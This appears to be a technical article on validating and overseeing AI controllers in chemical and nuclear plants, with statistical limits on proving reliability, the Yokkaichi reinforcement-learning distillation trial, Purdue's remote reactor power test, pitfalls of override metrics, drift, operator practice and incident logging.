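After 300 successes in a row, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is just under 1 per cent. If the true probability of failure were 1 per cent or more, a run of 300 successes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

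Suppose the vessel has 12 real upsets a year, most of them too small to reach the trip.

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands needed without a failure | Time at 12 upsets a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 years |

If the controller fails once during testing, showing that it fails no more than 1 time in 100 takes 473 demands, or 39 years. Six months in shadow mode would include about six upsets. Even if the controller diagnosed all six correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

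A plant could test the claim in the first row in two and a half years. That claim matches the tenfold reduction in risk that IEC 61511 allows for a safeguard in the ordinary control system. However, the 12 upsets a year would have to resemble the faults that the safeguard is for. The hazard calculation assumed a serious surplus only once in ten years, so observing 29 of them would take almost three centuries.

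Simulators can supply demands much faster, but the runs are seldom independent. If 25 crews each do 12 runs, a crew with a bad habit may repeat it in all 12. For m runs per crew and a correlation of r between them, the usual adjustment is

effective number = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If the correlation between runs is 0.2, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 94 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 1 to about 3 per cent. Testers can run the controller alone through thousands of simulated faults overnight, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault in the simulator and would not include the operator.

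### Thirty-five days in control of a distillation column

The best-documented closed-loop trial of AI in a chemical plant took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional control had failed to both keep the liquid level steady in one column and make full use of waste heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

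The project went through most of the six stages. The AI learned by trial and error in a simulator, and engineers then checked it against past and live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they returned it to training. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 to examine, far more than the number of cases a plant could collect from upsets.

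The AI then controlled the valves for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It worked within rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in those 840 hours.

The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control for almost a year, through changes of about 40°C in outdoor temperature, with 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain this column's level. According to Control Global, by 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. All these results come from the owner and the supplier.

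For events that happen at random times, a period T without one rules out only rates above about 3 ÷ T at the same confidence. Thirty-five days without a takeover are compatible with a true rate of one every 12 days, and four years without a problem are compatible with one every 16 months. The record is good for saving steam, but much too short to count the AI as a safeguard against an accident.

The four years may not cover a single controller either. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews with plant staff, reports that a new and more stable version began work in April 2022. Both can be true if the old version would still have worked, but then the evidence from the 35 days comes from a version that the plant replaced.

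The interviews also add context to "no manual takeover". During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who ask permission before using an "off" switch do not have full authority in practice, even if the procedure grants it. The staff now report complete confidence in the system.

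### Purdue's reactor test

In July 2026 researchers announced the remote power adjustments at PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor. It produces about enough energy to run ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026).

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the automation of one narrow task: holding the reactor's power steady against small fluctuations by moving an auxiliary rod. The team first used an ordinary digital control loop and then a model trained by reinforcement learning. Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia worked together in real time, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments.

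The reactor's own systems and licensed staff controlled everything else. Theos and colleagues explain that data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and that commands can reach only the auxiliary rod, which has separate equipment. The AI therefore could not move the three ordinary control rods that operators use to start the reactor, make large changes in power and shut it down. When the researchers measured the auxiliary rod's effect, an operator compensated for each of its movements. Chatzidakis lists three licensed operators in the Purdue team, one of whom is Chatzidakis.

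Three kinds of limit applied to the design:

- The auxiliary rod can make only small changes to the chain reaction.
- The predictive controller in Theos and colleagues' system plans within limits on power, on the rate at which power changes, and on reactivity, a measure of how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away.
- In the semi-autonomous design that Chatzidakis describes, fixed rules restrict the actions the AI can consider, and the software excludes any action whose predicted result would break a safety constraint.

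Idaho National Laboratory gives no numerical limits for the July test and doesn't say whether the reinforcement-learning model used the same constraints as the predictive controller. It does say that the reactor's safety systems had final authority throughout.

The test is good evidence that such a connection can work over a long distance, and its physical limits are a useful model for other plants. But it involved small fluctuations at a very small reactor, and the announcement reports no deliberate fault, wrong command or emergency takeover. It is therefore weak evidence of how operators and AI would share control of a power station when something goes wrong.

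### Why acceptance and override rates mislead

Managers will want a simple measure of how well the vessel's adviser works once it is in service. The acceptance rate is the easiest to collect, but it can rise without the advice getting better. Suppose operators accept 12 of 20 important recommendations, or 60 per cent. If an update adds 180 trivial recommendations and operators accept 178 of them, the overall rate rises to 95 per cent, even though the important advice is no better.

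A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. The controller may have improved, the plant may have had fewer disturbances that month, or the operators may have stopped checking. At Yokkaichi, some operators who wanted to stop the AI asked first, and a count of completed overrides would leave out those cases.

Plant staff should count overrides per upset, separate important advice from routine advice, and record how long each approval took. On the vessel, checking the advice properly takes about 180 s, so an operator who approves it within 10 s cannot have obtained a new gauge reading. Engineers should also investigate a random sample of accepted recommendations to find the true causes. If 5 per cent of the accepted advice is wrong, a sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no wrong advice, so engineers need to build up a larger sample over several months.

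### Drift and software changes

A controller can become less accurate without being altered, because the plant changes. Suppose deposits narrow the vessel's outlet valve, so that each point of opening passes 0.0004 cubic metres per second instead of 0.0005. The usual 4-point correction for the slow fault now leaves a fifth of the surplus, so the level keeps rising at 0.6 cm a minute, slowly enough for an operator to think the advice has worked.

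Theos and colleagues concluded that engineers have to recheck a model regularly against new data, even if they tested it on old data before installation. Their system has a statistical test that can help. It squares the difference between a measured value and its prediction, then divides by the normal variance of that difference. In a healthy system, the result exceeds 3.84 in about 5 per cent of checks. One check a second would produce about 180 false alarms an hour, so the team suggests tracking the alarm rate over time. On the vessel, a rate that stayed at 15 per cent after every valve movement would be a reason to inspect the valve.

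Retraining the controller to correct drift can reinforce its mistakes. If operators usually accept its diagnosis, the records will list that diagnosis as the cause. The training data should use the causes that maintenance staff found when they opened the equipment.

Every change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A retrained model should go back to historical data and shadow mode, and a reworded message should go back to the simulator. If a supplier can update a language model remotely without telling the plant, nobody can be sure that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. The contract should lock the version, and the plant should keep the previous version ready. The Yokkaichi team is keeping its current model available while it develops a new one, in case the new one performs poorly.

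### Practice for the operators

The plant also has to maintain the operators' ability to work without the controller. Bainbridge's warning about fading skill applies directly to Yokkaichi. Operators used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year, and with the AI in control they hardly do it at all. The staff say that they can always stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for this column meant manual control, so the fallback depends on a skill they now have few chances to practise. One staff member points out that people can learn new methods by watching the AI. This may improve their understanding, but it does not give them practice in controlling the valves.

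Real upsets on the vessel are too rare to give crews enough practice. If five crews share 12 upsets a year, each crew handles two or three. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a crew gets wrong advice about once in four years. Each crew therefore needs regular simulator sessions that include deliberately wrong recommendations, and short periods of controlling the real vessel by hand. Trainers should record how far the level swings and how long it takes to settle, and compare the results from year to year. If the results get worse, the crew needs more practice before the controller gets any more authority.

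### Recording what each side knew

After an incident, investigators need to know what information the operator and the controller had at each moment. The following log covers a slow fault in which the operator rejects correct advice about the vessel because of a problem downstream.

| Time | Controller | Operator | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | Detects a surplus of 0.002 m³/s | Is dealing with a furnace alarm | 1.05 m |
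| 130 s | Displays advice to open the outlet by 4 points | Has the furnace display open | 1.07 m |
| 300 s | Has received no reply | Reads the advice and asks for a gauge reading, which is 1.15 m | 1.15 m |
| 400 s | Records the rejection and notifies the shift supervisor | Hears by phone that the downstream tank is nearly full, and rejects the advice | 1.20 m |
| 820 s | Still predicts a trip | Shift supervisor has the upstream unit cut the inflow, and the level stops rising | 1.41 m |

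Because the log includes the phone call, a reader can see that the controller lacked a signal from the downstream tank. If the call were missing, the operator would appear to have rejected good advice and let the level reach the alarm, and a manager might respond by telling operators to trust the controller more.

Ordinary control systems do not record phone calls, so the "reject" button should offer a few short reasons, such as "other equipment affected" or "reading doubtful". The log should also record the exact on-screen message, the age of the data behind it, the software version and who had control of the valve. It should be kept on a computer where the controller can only add new entries. Engineers can then replay the incident through the next version of the controller, with the tank signal added, before operators see any of its advice.
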